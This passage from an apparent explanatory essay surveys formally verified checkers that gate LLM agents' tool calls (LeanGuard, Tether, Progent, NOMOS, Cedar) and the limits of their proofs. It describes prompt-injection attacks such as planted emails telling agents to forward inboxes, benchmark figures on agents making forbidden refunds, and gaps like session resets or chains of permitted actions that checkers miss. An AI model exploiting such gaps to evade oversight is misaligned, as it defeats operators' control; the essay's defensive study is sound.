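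The same rules could be placed outside the checker, but they would be less effective there. If they are in the agent's prompt, planted text can override them. Checks written into each tool are more reliable, but AWS warns that they become hard to audit once scattered over many tools. A person could approve every call, but would probably soon approve them without reading.

However, the arguments of some calls don't show what the call will do. A call that runs a shell command may have only one argument, a line of text that can start a program of any length. Tether, the checker for shell commands built by Sistla and colleagues, therefore runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system, records which files it reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards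 both.

Suppose a firm lets its coding agent upload status reports but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory into the report file, and runs exactly the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. It gives every file $f$ a sensitivity label $\sigma(f)$ and, in simplified form, applies two rules:

$$\text{copy } f \text{ to } g:\ \sigma(g) := \sigma(f), \qquad \text{upload } g \text{ allowed} \iff \sigma(g) = \text{public}.$$

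Tether can only estimate how data moves inside a program, and its estimates are cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. On two benchmarks of coding tasks, it stopped every attack whose actions it could trace. It blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other.

### How LeanGuard handles a refund

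Suppose a customer asks to return a lamp, and the agent proposes a return that would send £40 to a card the customer didn't use for the order. LeanGuard, the checker built by Sankar and colleagues, holds the call, takes its snapshot of the database and evaluates the retail policy, roughly like this:

| Rule | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the return tool | The policy itself | Pass |
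| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Database and session record | Pass |
| The agent has read this order's status | Record of earlier events | Pass |
| The order has arrived | Database | Pass |
| The money goes to an allowed payment method | Database | Fail |
| The customer has confirmed this exact return | Confirmation record | Fail |

LeanGuard blocks the call, and the agent can then propose a refund to the original card and ask the customer to confirm it. The confirmation covers only that order, amount and destination, and it can be used only once.

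The rule about the return tool is a permit, and the others are requirements. The retail policy has no prohibitions, but Sankar and colleagues wrote policies for other applications that prohibit erasing audit logs and exporting credentials under any circumstances.

#### Rules about the past

Whether the agent has read the order's status depends on earlier events, which the database may not show. LeanGuard keeps its own history of events $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, with $e_n$ the latest, and has three operators for asking about it. PREVIOUS asks about the event just before. The other two have these definitions:

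$$\text{ONCE } p \iff \exists i \le n:\ p(e_i),$$

$$p \text{ SINCE } q \iff \exists i \le n:\ q(e_i) \wedge \forall j\,(i < j \le n):\ p(e_j).$$

A policy can restrict each operator to a period of time, or to events about a particular customer or order. Without the second restriction, an agent could read the status of one order and then refund another.

LeanGuard records a reservation before a refund call goes out. Suppose it allows a refund, but the payment system doesn't answer. Because the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays, and a rule that allows only one refund blocks a retry. If the history recorded only completed refunds, the agent could send the same refund again and the customer might be paid twice.

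LeanGuard's refusal when evidence is missing matters most for rules that contain a "not", such as "this order has not already been refunded". If the record is missing, a carelessly written program might treat "refunded" as false, which makes "not refunded" true, and the program pays the refund.

#### The theorem and the work behind it

The guarantee that every allowed call satisfies the policy would mean little if the program itself defined what the policy means. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the rules independently of the program, using a Lean library for temporal logic. The library's operators refer to later events, so the researchers reversed the order of the history. "At some earlier event" then becomes "eventually", which the library already defines.

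They proved that, for every formula and every possible history, the program returns "true" exactly when the formula is true under the independent definition. They extended the proof to the whole decision, including error handling. Lean checks these proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so no tool call waits for a proof.

The policies for the shop, airline and telephone company contain 45 rules for 43 tools. The airline's 14 rules take up 288 of the 583 lines of Lean, while the shop's 17 rules take up 97. For a second benchmark with many more tools, one template of eight rules was enough, but it needed 199 reviewed descriptions of what each tool accepts and changes. For a firm with hundreds of tools, writing and checking those descriptions could easily be more work than writing the rules.

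### What happened in tests

Sankar and colleagues first tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. Five Qwen models each attempted all 278 tasks without a guard, with LeanGuard giving no reasons for its refusals, and with LeanGuard explaining them.

The unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of their 1,390 runs, while the guarded agents executed none. If the software worked, the guarded count had to be zero, because LeanGuard runs only the calls the policy allows, and Sankar and colleagues used the same policy to count violations. The true number of forbidden calls by unguarded agents is probably higher than 33, because the count leaves out calls that lacked only the customer's consent, which can't be determined from a recording.

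Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the runs against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of unguarded runs and 6.5 per cent of runs with LeanGuard and explanations. An audit found that some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements missing from the Lean policy or confirmations that the test software had recorded wrongly.

The guard's effect on task success varied by domain:

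| Tasks completed | No guard | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall fall from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent is not statistically significant. But retail success fell by almost eight points, and it fell from 86.9 to 75.0 per cent in a separate test that ran one model four times on the benchmark's official test tasks. A shop should probably expect somewhat lower task success. Part of the drop may come from a rule that Sankar and colleagues made stricter than the benchmark's own, which lets the agent modify an order only once. That rule stopped 158 calls.

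The next test used DTap, a benchmark in which attackers either instruct the agent directly or plant instructions in something it reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent and of indirect attacks from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. It also cut the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

The main reason was that Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them, so an agent couldn't book a flight for an attacker or a customer. About half of the lost legitimate tasks were medical ones in which LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering the patient. Excluding the medical tasks, success on legitimate work still fell from 60.2 to 24.3 per cent.

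In telecom, where ordinary tasks seldom change a record, the agents completed 75.1 per cent of legitimate tasks without the guard and 75.3 per cent with it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. This is good evidence for guarding an agent that mostly looks things up.

The τ²-bench agents could change records, but only the DTap agents faced attackers, and those agents couldn't change anything. Neither benchmark therefore tested the case that would worry a retailer most, in which an attacker tries to get a refund from an agent allowed to make one. The attacks that still succeeded on DTap did harm through the agent's written replies, which LeanGuard doesn't check.

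### What should happen after a refusal?

An agent that is told only that its call did not run often repeats the call. Given only that message, one of the smaller Qwen models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. When LeanGuard identified the broken rule and gave a hint, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions.

Across all five models, Sankar and colleagues counted 983 blocked calls when refusals came without an explanation and 719 when they came with one. Agents given explanations also more often met the missing requirement, for example by looking up the customer first, and then completed the action. These recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent of refused actions.

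That still looks low partly because many of the calls had no legitimate version. Of the 1,613 refusals on policy grounds, 191 were for actions the agent had already completed and 153 were for actions the policy doesn't allow at all. Another 534 came mostly from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone.

Four of the five models solved more tasks when the checker explained its refusals than when it gave bare refusals. The largest model solved fewer, but the difference seems to come mostly from chance variation in the conversations. In 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved with bare refusals but not with explanations, the checker refused nothing in the run with explanations, so the agent never saw one.

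#### Letting Lean correct the call

Lean can also search for a correction itself. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can reduce the figure to 40 and prove that the policy permits the new call.

The search tries up to 32 nearby calls in order of preference. Each must be an edit that somebody has defined in advance as preserving the user's intent. A proof that the policy allows a correction therefore doesn't show that the user wants it. Whether the user does depends on how well the edits were chosen.

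Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals. It could fix only those caused by a wrong argument, and it found a proved correction for 88 of these 252, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction sent a refund to the payment method the customer had used for the order. In another 18, it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them. There is weak evidence that some would have helped. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. But an agent that finds the right correction may already be doing better on the task.

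This kind of repair is attractive for an entrenched model because it doesn't depend on the model understanding a refusal. The correction also stays close to what the agent proposed, whereas a basic shield substitutes an arbitrary safe move.

### What do other designs prove?

"Formally verified" can mean quite different things. LeanGuard's proof is about the program that interprets the rules. Other designs include proofs about the rules themselves or about how the rules may change, and some rely only on tests.

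AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) belongs to the last group. It is a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The response can also stop the action, substitute another or ask a language model to reconsider. In tests, hand-written rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots. When a language model wrote the rules for the robots, 96 per cent of the flagged actions were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

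#### Permissions that can only shrink

A fixed policy may be too loose for one task and too strict for another. An agent that summarises emails does not need to send any, while an agent told to reply to Alice must be able to send one. Progent therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request and update it as the agent gathers more information.

This creates an obvious danger, since planted text might fool the model that writes the policy. Shi and colleagues deal with it by having a solver, a program that decides logical questions, compare every proposed policy $P'$ with the present one $P$. The update takes effect automatically only if

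$$\text{allowed}(P') \subseteq \text{allowed}(P).$$

An update that adds permissions needs approval. In one example, an agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the policy is narrowed to allow Slack messages only to her. A planted email then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy writer proposes an update allowing this, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it. In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, and Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent.

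Shi and colleagues prove that permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the first policy was narrow enough. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model and found that 5.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Most of these involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request alone couldn't exclude the attacker's account.

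Progent did not reduce violations on τ²-bench, where the rules come from a company. Sankar and colleagues found executed violations in 2.6 per cent of runs with Progent and 2.0 per cent without a guard, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that a retailer can't reliably enforce its refund rules with a policy derived from the customer's request. It isn't a fair test of Progent's main purpose, though, because Sankar and colleagues measured compliance with their own Lean policy.

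#### Turning a written policy into rules

In NOMOS, a language model reads the company's policy document and proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work. Many of the proposed rules could not. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in, so the agent could never have served anyone.

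Yu and colleagues found faults of this kind in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. After rules were repaired, rejected or merged as duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. The checks need only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables, so they run in milliseconds without a theorem prover.

A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. Given the instruction to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment, the model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests whenever the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. An organisation that has used an agent for a long time would normally have plenty of such records, which gives it an advantage over one starting afresh.

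With NOMOS in place, violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the airline agent's state-changing calls, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent of the retail agent's. The unguarded figures are far higher than those of Sankar and colleagues, probably because Yu and colleagues could count missing confirmations. If the policy is read more permissively, so that one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the unguarded airline figure is 36.8 per cent.

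NOMOS also stopped every payment to the attacker in the banking tasks. Its rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it refused legitimate payments when the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

#### Separating plans from data, and other approaches

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the agent's plan apart from the untrusted data the agent reads, and attaches permissions that limit where the data may go. A planted sentence in an email might then change the text of a summary, but it couldn't add a step that sends the summary to a stranger. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL eliminated successful attacks for some models, but that the agents completed fewer tasks. CaMeL is less convenient for an entrenched agent than a checker at the tool boundary, because the firm has to rebuild the program around the model.

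FORGE uses a language model to translate a policy document into Datalog, a simple logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. FORGE's builders check the translation by hand and test whether it covers the original clauses. The system also keeps a graph of which events led to which, so a rule can test whether a message depends on a confidential file. Yu and colleagues report that success on six selected customer-service tasks rose from 58 to 98 per cent, an impressive gain but on a very small sample.

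In VeriGuard, a language model writes each policy function, and a Python verifier tries to prove that the function meets a formal contract, in the style of the Hoare logic used for the Paris trains. If the proof fails, the model tries again. At run time, another language model translates the agent's data into the inputs the function expects. If that model turns "£400" into "£40", the function will check the wrong amount even though it has been verified.

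Pro2Guard resembles a probabilistic shield. It learns a Markov model from records of an agent's earlier runs, estimates the chance that the current run will reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that chance is too high. It can therefore act before any single call breaks a rule, but its estimates may be wrong in situations the records don't cover.

| Design | What its builders establish before the agent acts |
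|---|---|
| AgentSpec | How well the rules perform in tests |
| Progent | Permissions cannot grow without approval |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot rewrite the agent's plan |
| FORGE | The formal rules cover the clauses of the written policy |
| VeriGuard | Each policy function meets its contract |
| Pro2Guard | A statistical estimate of future risk |
| NOMOS | Each rule can function with the available tools |
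| LeanGuard | The checker's verdicts match the policy's formal meaning |
| Tether | The policy has chosen properties, such as no network access after reading a secret |

Most of these achievements are compatible. A retailer could check its rules for deadlocks as NOMOS does and run them in a checker with LeanGuard's proof. Nobody seems to have combined them yet.

### Cedar and the checkers now in use

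The most prominent commercial example is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway checks the agent's tool calls against the customer's policies and blocks any call that no policy permits. It also hides tools that the policies would always refuse, so the agent doesn't try to use them.

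The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for deciding who may do what in ordinary software. A retailer could permit refunds below $500 and forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

Cedar has no loops and no memory, which makes its policies easy to analyse mathematically. AWS gives the example of one policy that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund the first was supposed to allow, and the analysis reports the conflict. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception, which permits more orders even though it looks like a restriction. The analysis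 identifies the action that the new version permits in more cases. Customers can also describe a policy in English, have a language model translate it into Cedar, and use the same analysis to find mistakes. AWS says this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure.

#### Which parts are verified?

Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes Amazon staff as saying that AgentCore's policy feature uses Lean to prove the policy language correct. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* explains that the team built a model of that language, Cedar, in Lean and proved safety and security properties of the model. Customers run a separate program written in Rust.

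The team feeds the same randomly generated inputs to the Rust program and the model and looks for differences. Hicks described millions of such tests in *Cedar*, when the model was still in Dafny. This is strong evidence that the Rust program behaves like the model, but testing could miss a rare discrepancy. In LeanGuard, by contrast, the theorem is about the program that makes the decision.

The facts behind the decision matter at least as much. In AWS's examples, a customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the agent can't alter. But the agent supplies the date for the 90-day refund rule as an argument of the tool call. If that date is wrong, Cedar will still apply the rule to it correctly. To catch the error, the refund tool would have to compare the date with the order record, as LeanGuard does with its snapshot.

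#### Adding memory

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a planted instruction can lead an agent through a series of calls that each look ordinary. Cedar evaluates each request alone, so it can't require an approval before a sale or limit the total of several refunds. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns agents' instructions into formal policies, leaves rules like these to future work.

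In August 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's automated analysis, one of its main attractions, is not available for rules about earlier events. LeanGuard shows that a checker with memory can still have a correctness proof. But such a proof concerns how the checker applies the rules, so an administrator couldn't use it to find rules that conflict.

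Amazon's example shows how easily such a rule could be wrong. Transfers must not exceed $5,000 in total, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the sum is still zero, so it allows all three, for a total of $6,000. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers, makes it refuse the third. LeanGuard's reservations address the same problem.

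AgentCore customers can already use these rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists limits of 25 rules per policy engine and a 24-hour window. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to combine their policies with Amazon's filters for planted instructions and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

The history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. A rule that allows one refund per order therefore starts counting again when a new session begins. The retailer still needs to check refunds against its own payment records to stop a customer from collecting the same refund in two sessions.

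## What does the proof cover, and what lies outside it?

A checker can apply a one-refund rule correctly in every session and still let a customer collect the same refund twice. When this happens, the proof is still valid, but one of its conditions has not been met.

Write $w$ for everything that happens while the system runs, $M$ for the set of histories that the world model permits, and $\varphi$ for the specification. The theorem behind a checker then has roughly this form:

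$$w \in M \ \wedge\ \text{inputs are true} \ \wedge\ \text{every consequential action is checked} \ \Rightarrow\ w \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

The system's owner wants to know whether harm will occur, so $\varphi$ must also rule out that harm. The full guarantee is that the specified harm will not occur if the specification matches what people want, the world model is accurate, the checker's inputs are true and every consequential action passes through the checker. A refund checker makes no forecasts, so it hardly needs the condition about the world model. Sankar and colleagues state LeanGuard's guarantee with the other three conditions.

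Suppose the four conditions fail at some point in a year with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$. However the failures are related,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4.$$

The proof makes this bound possible but doesn't reduce any of the four terms. If the chance of a faulty specification were 5 per cent and the other three added up to 0.5 per cent, the owner would gain far more from reviewing the specification than from any further proof about the checker.

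### Does the specification rule out the harm?

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how a system can meet a sensible specification and still do what its designers wanted to prevent. It uses the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and an intruder to advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The designers first stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

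In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier to check ten properties of these networks. Two concern an intruder directly ahead and require that the network never advises continuing without a turn. The verifier proved both for all 42 networks it tested. Most of the other properties also held. One failed on 35 networks, in a way that Katz and colleagues considered acceptable. Another failure revealed a real fault that needed retraining. Some checks timed out.

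Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but in flight the system gives new advice every second while both aircraft move. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this whole loop under generous assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They started from every state in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether a flight could reach any of these states from outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles.

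Bak and Tran usually found a collision course in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, and the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but that was too late. In another, the aircraft was moving out of the intruder's path and the system turned it back. They could prove safety only for a version that rounds its inputs, and only under narrower conditions, such as when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second they found another collision in the original system.

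Even where the properties in the earlier proofs held, they did not together guarantee that the aircraft would not collide. These were prototype networks, so the result doesn't show that an aircraft in service is unsafe. It also isn't an argument against formal methods, since random testing did much worse at finding the problem. Only about seven of 150 million simulated encounters in which the two aircraft began at different heights ended in a collision.

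A specification can also leave out something that everybody takes for granted. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified programs that keep copies of data on several servers in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The specification of one, IronFleet, did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, the verifier still accepted it. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a payment system verified against a specification with the same gap could pay a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement.

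*PolicyBank* (2026) gives a definition that covers such cases for agents. Let $\pi_{\text{spec}}$ be the policy that the written rules express and $\pi_{\text{req}}$ the policy that the organisation actually requires. A policy gap exists if they disagree about some action $a$ in some state $s$:

$$\exists\, (s,a):\ \pi_{\text{spec}}(s,a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(s,a).$$

The written rules can allow an action that the organisation would refuse, in which case the checker lets harm through, or forbid one that it would allow, which results in a false denial. Customers and staff will probably complain about false denials, but a rule that is too loose may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

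### How accurate are specifications written by AI?

Language models now draft many of these rules from ordinary policy documents. Suppose a retailer wants the customer to confirm before any refund goes out. With $\mathsf{F}$ for "now or at some later step", a model might write

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{confirmed}).$$

This is a grammatical formula, but it lets the agent pay first and ask afterwards. The rule should refer to the past:

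$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{ONCE confirmed}).$$

Even the corrected version lets one confirmation cover any number of refunds. A program can check a formula's grammar, but only someone who knows what the retailer meant can spot either of these mistakes.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that language models write grammatically valid formulas in temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time, and valid descriptions of planning problems 96.1 per cent of the time on one benchmark. But on open-ended tasks, no study in the survey reported models getting the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Some systems reduce these errors by asking the user to resolve ambiguities, and others by breaking a requirement into smaller parts, but neither method eliminates them.

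Errors also accumulate over a whole policy. LeanGuard's retail policy has 17 rules. If a model got each rule wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 were right would be

$$0.9^{17} \approx 0.17.$$

Refund rules are narrower than the tasks in the survey, so the real figure may well be better. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the formal rules for a similar retail policy. An agent running under those rules obeyed the policy in every test and completed 42.11 per cent of its tasks. Both results matched those for hand-written rules, although Claude had added some unnecessary checks. The tests used only benign tasks, so they could not show whether the rules would stop an attacker. With NOMOS, by contrast, Yu and colleagues found that more than a third of the airline rules a model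 proposed could not have worked.

Sankar and colleagues sensibly corrected their AI-drafted rules by hand, but reviewers can miss errors. A proof can't help unless someone first writes the intention down formally, and that text might also be wrong. Tests can find some of the errors. Fonseca and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking a program to see whether it still passes verification against its specification, as they did with a seven-line change to IronFleet. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based checker for agents' tools, treats its rules as an executable policy that may be incomplete. It recommends similar tests, along with scenarios written by people who did not write the rules.

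### Does the world behave like the model?

The level in the small water tank must stay between 1 and 9. The shield lets the controller open the valve at level 5 based on the assumption in the world model that demand removes 1 or 2 units in every step.

Suppose nobody uses any water one night. The controller opens the valve when the level is 5, and the level rises to 8. The valve has to stay open for another step, which raises the level to 11. The tank overflows even though the proof is sound, because the theorem covers only tanks where demand never falls to zero.

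Engineers can widen the model to include zero demand and run the backward computation again. An open valve may now add 6 units in two steps, so the shield must forbid opening it above level 3. The tank is safe again, but the controller has fewer choices. If the engineers allow for still more variation, the choices run out:

| Demand per step in the model | Levels where a closed valve may open | Levels where the controller has a free choice |
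|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 | None |
| 0 to 4 | No safe strategy exists | No safe strategy exists |

If the model assumes demand between 0 and 3, the shield allows only one move whenever the valve is closed. Widening the range to between 0 and 4 empties the winning region, so there is no state from which the shield can guarantee safety. At level 4, for instance, opening the valve might overflow the tank and keeping it closed might drain it. A model that allows for a wider range of demand is more likely to hold, but if the range is too wide, the controller has no safe move.

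### Are the inputs true, and does the surrounding code work?

A checker acts on what other software passes to it, and in practice that other software is where many of the faults are. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the three verified systems. They found 16:

| Where the fault lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server treated one request as several commands |
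| Specification | 2 | Nothing required each request to run exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The faulty server belonged to a system called Verdi. Its connecting code separated commands with spaces and line breaks, but it didn't distinguish these from spaces and line breaks in a client's data. The verified part could therefore receive several commands when the client had sent one. It would carry out all of them correctly, much as a refund checker would correctly approve a refund based on a false order record.

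The study is small, covering three research prototypes, but the zero for protocol errors in the last row is impressive. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems contain many protocol errors. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no errors in its connecting code. The specifications, connecting code and tools that contained the 16 faults typically came to only a few hundred lines, and the researchers' testing kit could detect 13 of the faults automatically. A firm that has paid for a verified checker should probably put some of its remaining effort into testing those lines.

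LeanGuard has its own connecting code, an adapter that reads the company's database and prepares the facts for the checker. In the customer-service tests, faults in the adapter caused 72 of LeanGuard's 1,702 refusals. LeanGuard refuses a call when evidence is missing, so these faults prevented some work but did no damage. An adapter that supplied a wrong but plausible fact would be more dangerous, because the checker could then allow a call that it should refuse.

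#### Two faults in 2026

In April 2026 a programmer tested the AI-written, verified version of the zlib compression library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how an AI agent fed the program malformed files for about 19 hours, in more than 105 million runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a small file with an enormous stated size could crash the unverified part that opens archives. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof assumes that the runtime works correctly, as does the proof of any checker written in Lean.

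Another fault affected proofs themselves. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove a theorem whose real proof took mathematicians more than 350 years. The lines exploit a function that extracts part of a text. When a program asked for a piece starting at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave back the whole text. Anyone who trusted both could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then prove anything from that contradiction.

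The false proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code, and Lean's kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that option among the assumptions of any proof that uses it. LeanGuard's build process rejects theorems with non-standard assumptions, so it should have rejected this one. Lean's developers completed the repair within five days. Lean (2026) also lists several independent kernels, so users can check the same proof with more than one program.

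These precautions protect the theorem, but LeanGuard runs as compiled code. If a compiled function behaves differently from its definition in Lean, the checker's verdict could differ from the one in the theorem. This seems much less likely than a mistake in the rules or the adapter, but it is still a reason to keep the compiler and runtime up to date and to test the compiled program as well as prove properties of its source.

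#### Does every action reach the checker?

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a checker can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where its owner placed it.

### Harm through words

LeanGuard checks tool calls, but an agent can do some kinds of harm without making one. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that tried to cause harm through the text of a reply succeeded in 41.0 per cent of episodes without the guard and 30.2 per cent with it. In the medical tests, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded 21.4 to 37.0 per cent of the time. These included attempts to make the agent change a diagnosis or ignore a patient's allergies.

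A firm could send each reply through the checker as if it were a tool call. The checker could then apply rules about who receives the message and which files go with it, and compare any refund figure with the refunds it has approved. These rules are useful, but they cover only the parts of a message that a program can extract reliably. Whether the rest would mislead a patient depends on the medical facts and on how the patient understands it, and nobody knows how to write a formula for that. The firm would need a person or a guard model to judge it, and would have no proof that either was right.

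### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Suppose an agent in an accounts department is allowed to register new suppliers and to pay registered ones. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent pay anybody. Accountants have long dealt with this by giving the two jobs to different people.

A checker without memory can't reproduce that arrangement. If it judges each call alone by a rule $P$, then it allows exactly the sequences

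$$a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n \quad\text{with}\quad P(a_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

If $P$ allows both the registration and the payment, it allows one after the other. The firm can only forbid one of them altogether or accept the combination. A checker that keeps a history of actions can do better, for example by refusing payments to any supplier that the same agent registered.

Totals raise the same problem. A limit of £50 on each refund permits 200 refunds of £50, a total of £10,000. A specification that keeps track of past actions can rule out harmful sequences like this one, but its writers must foresee them. Here they must recognise the total as a risk and decide over what period, and for which agents and customers, to add up refunds. Koenighofer and colleagues also note that rules that count past risks tend to be hard to compute and to block actions because of earlier risks that did no harm.

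### Could proofs work in open-ended settings?

The argument so far has mostly concerned narrow tasks, but Dalrymple and colleagues hoped guaranteed safe AI would eventually extend far beyond them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that it won't, at least not soon enough to deal with the AI threats that matter most.

His central objection is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that certain internal errors would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

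Dickson also thinks the necessary models are far out of reach. To prove that a machine for making DNA can never produce something harmful, he argues, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation from. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

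#### Ammann's reply

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that a guarantee is always about a model but denies that the model must be exact. A model can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call this sound over-approximation, which means the model includes everything the real system might do and perhaps more. Widening the range of demand in the water tank is an example.

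Ammann's answer about DNA applies the same idea. A virus can't infect people unless it can enter human cells, so a screening system could reject every sequence that might make this possible, without simulating a whole body. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says current technology can't yet do the screening. A reader of Dickson's essay made the related complaint that the original proposal had asked only for machines that could not make certain pathogens, a much narrower requirement than preventing all harm.

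I don't think over-approximation settles the dispute, because how much it restricts a system depends on what is being modelled. The tank's engineers could allow for zero demand and still have a working controller, but if demand could vary from 0 to 4, no controller would be safe. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allowed for every way a person might react to a message would probably leave an agent with very little it could safely write.

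Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a backup when they disagree. In the tank, a rise from 5 to 8 in one step would show that demand had fallen to zero. But the rules require the valve to stay open for one more step, so a backup that obeyed them would still overflow the tank. The engineers would have to let the backup close the valve early and accept some extra wear. A monitor is therefore useful only if the system can still recover when the model has failed.

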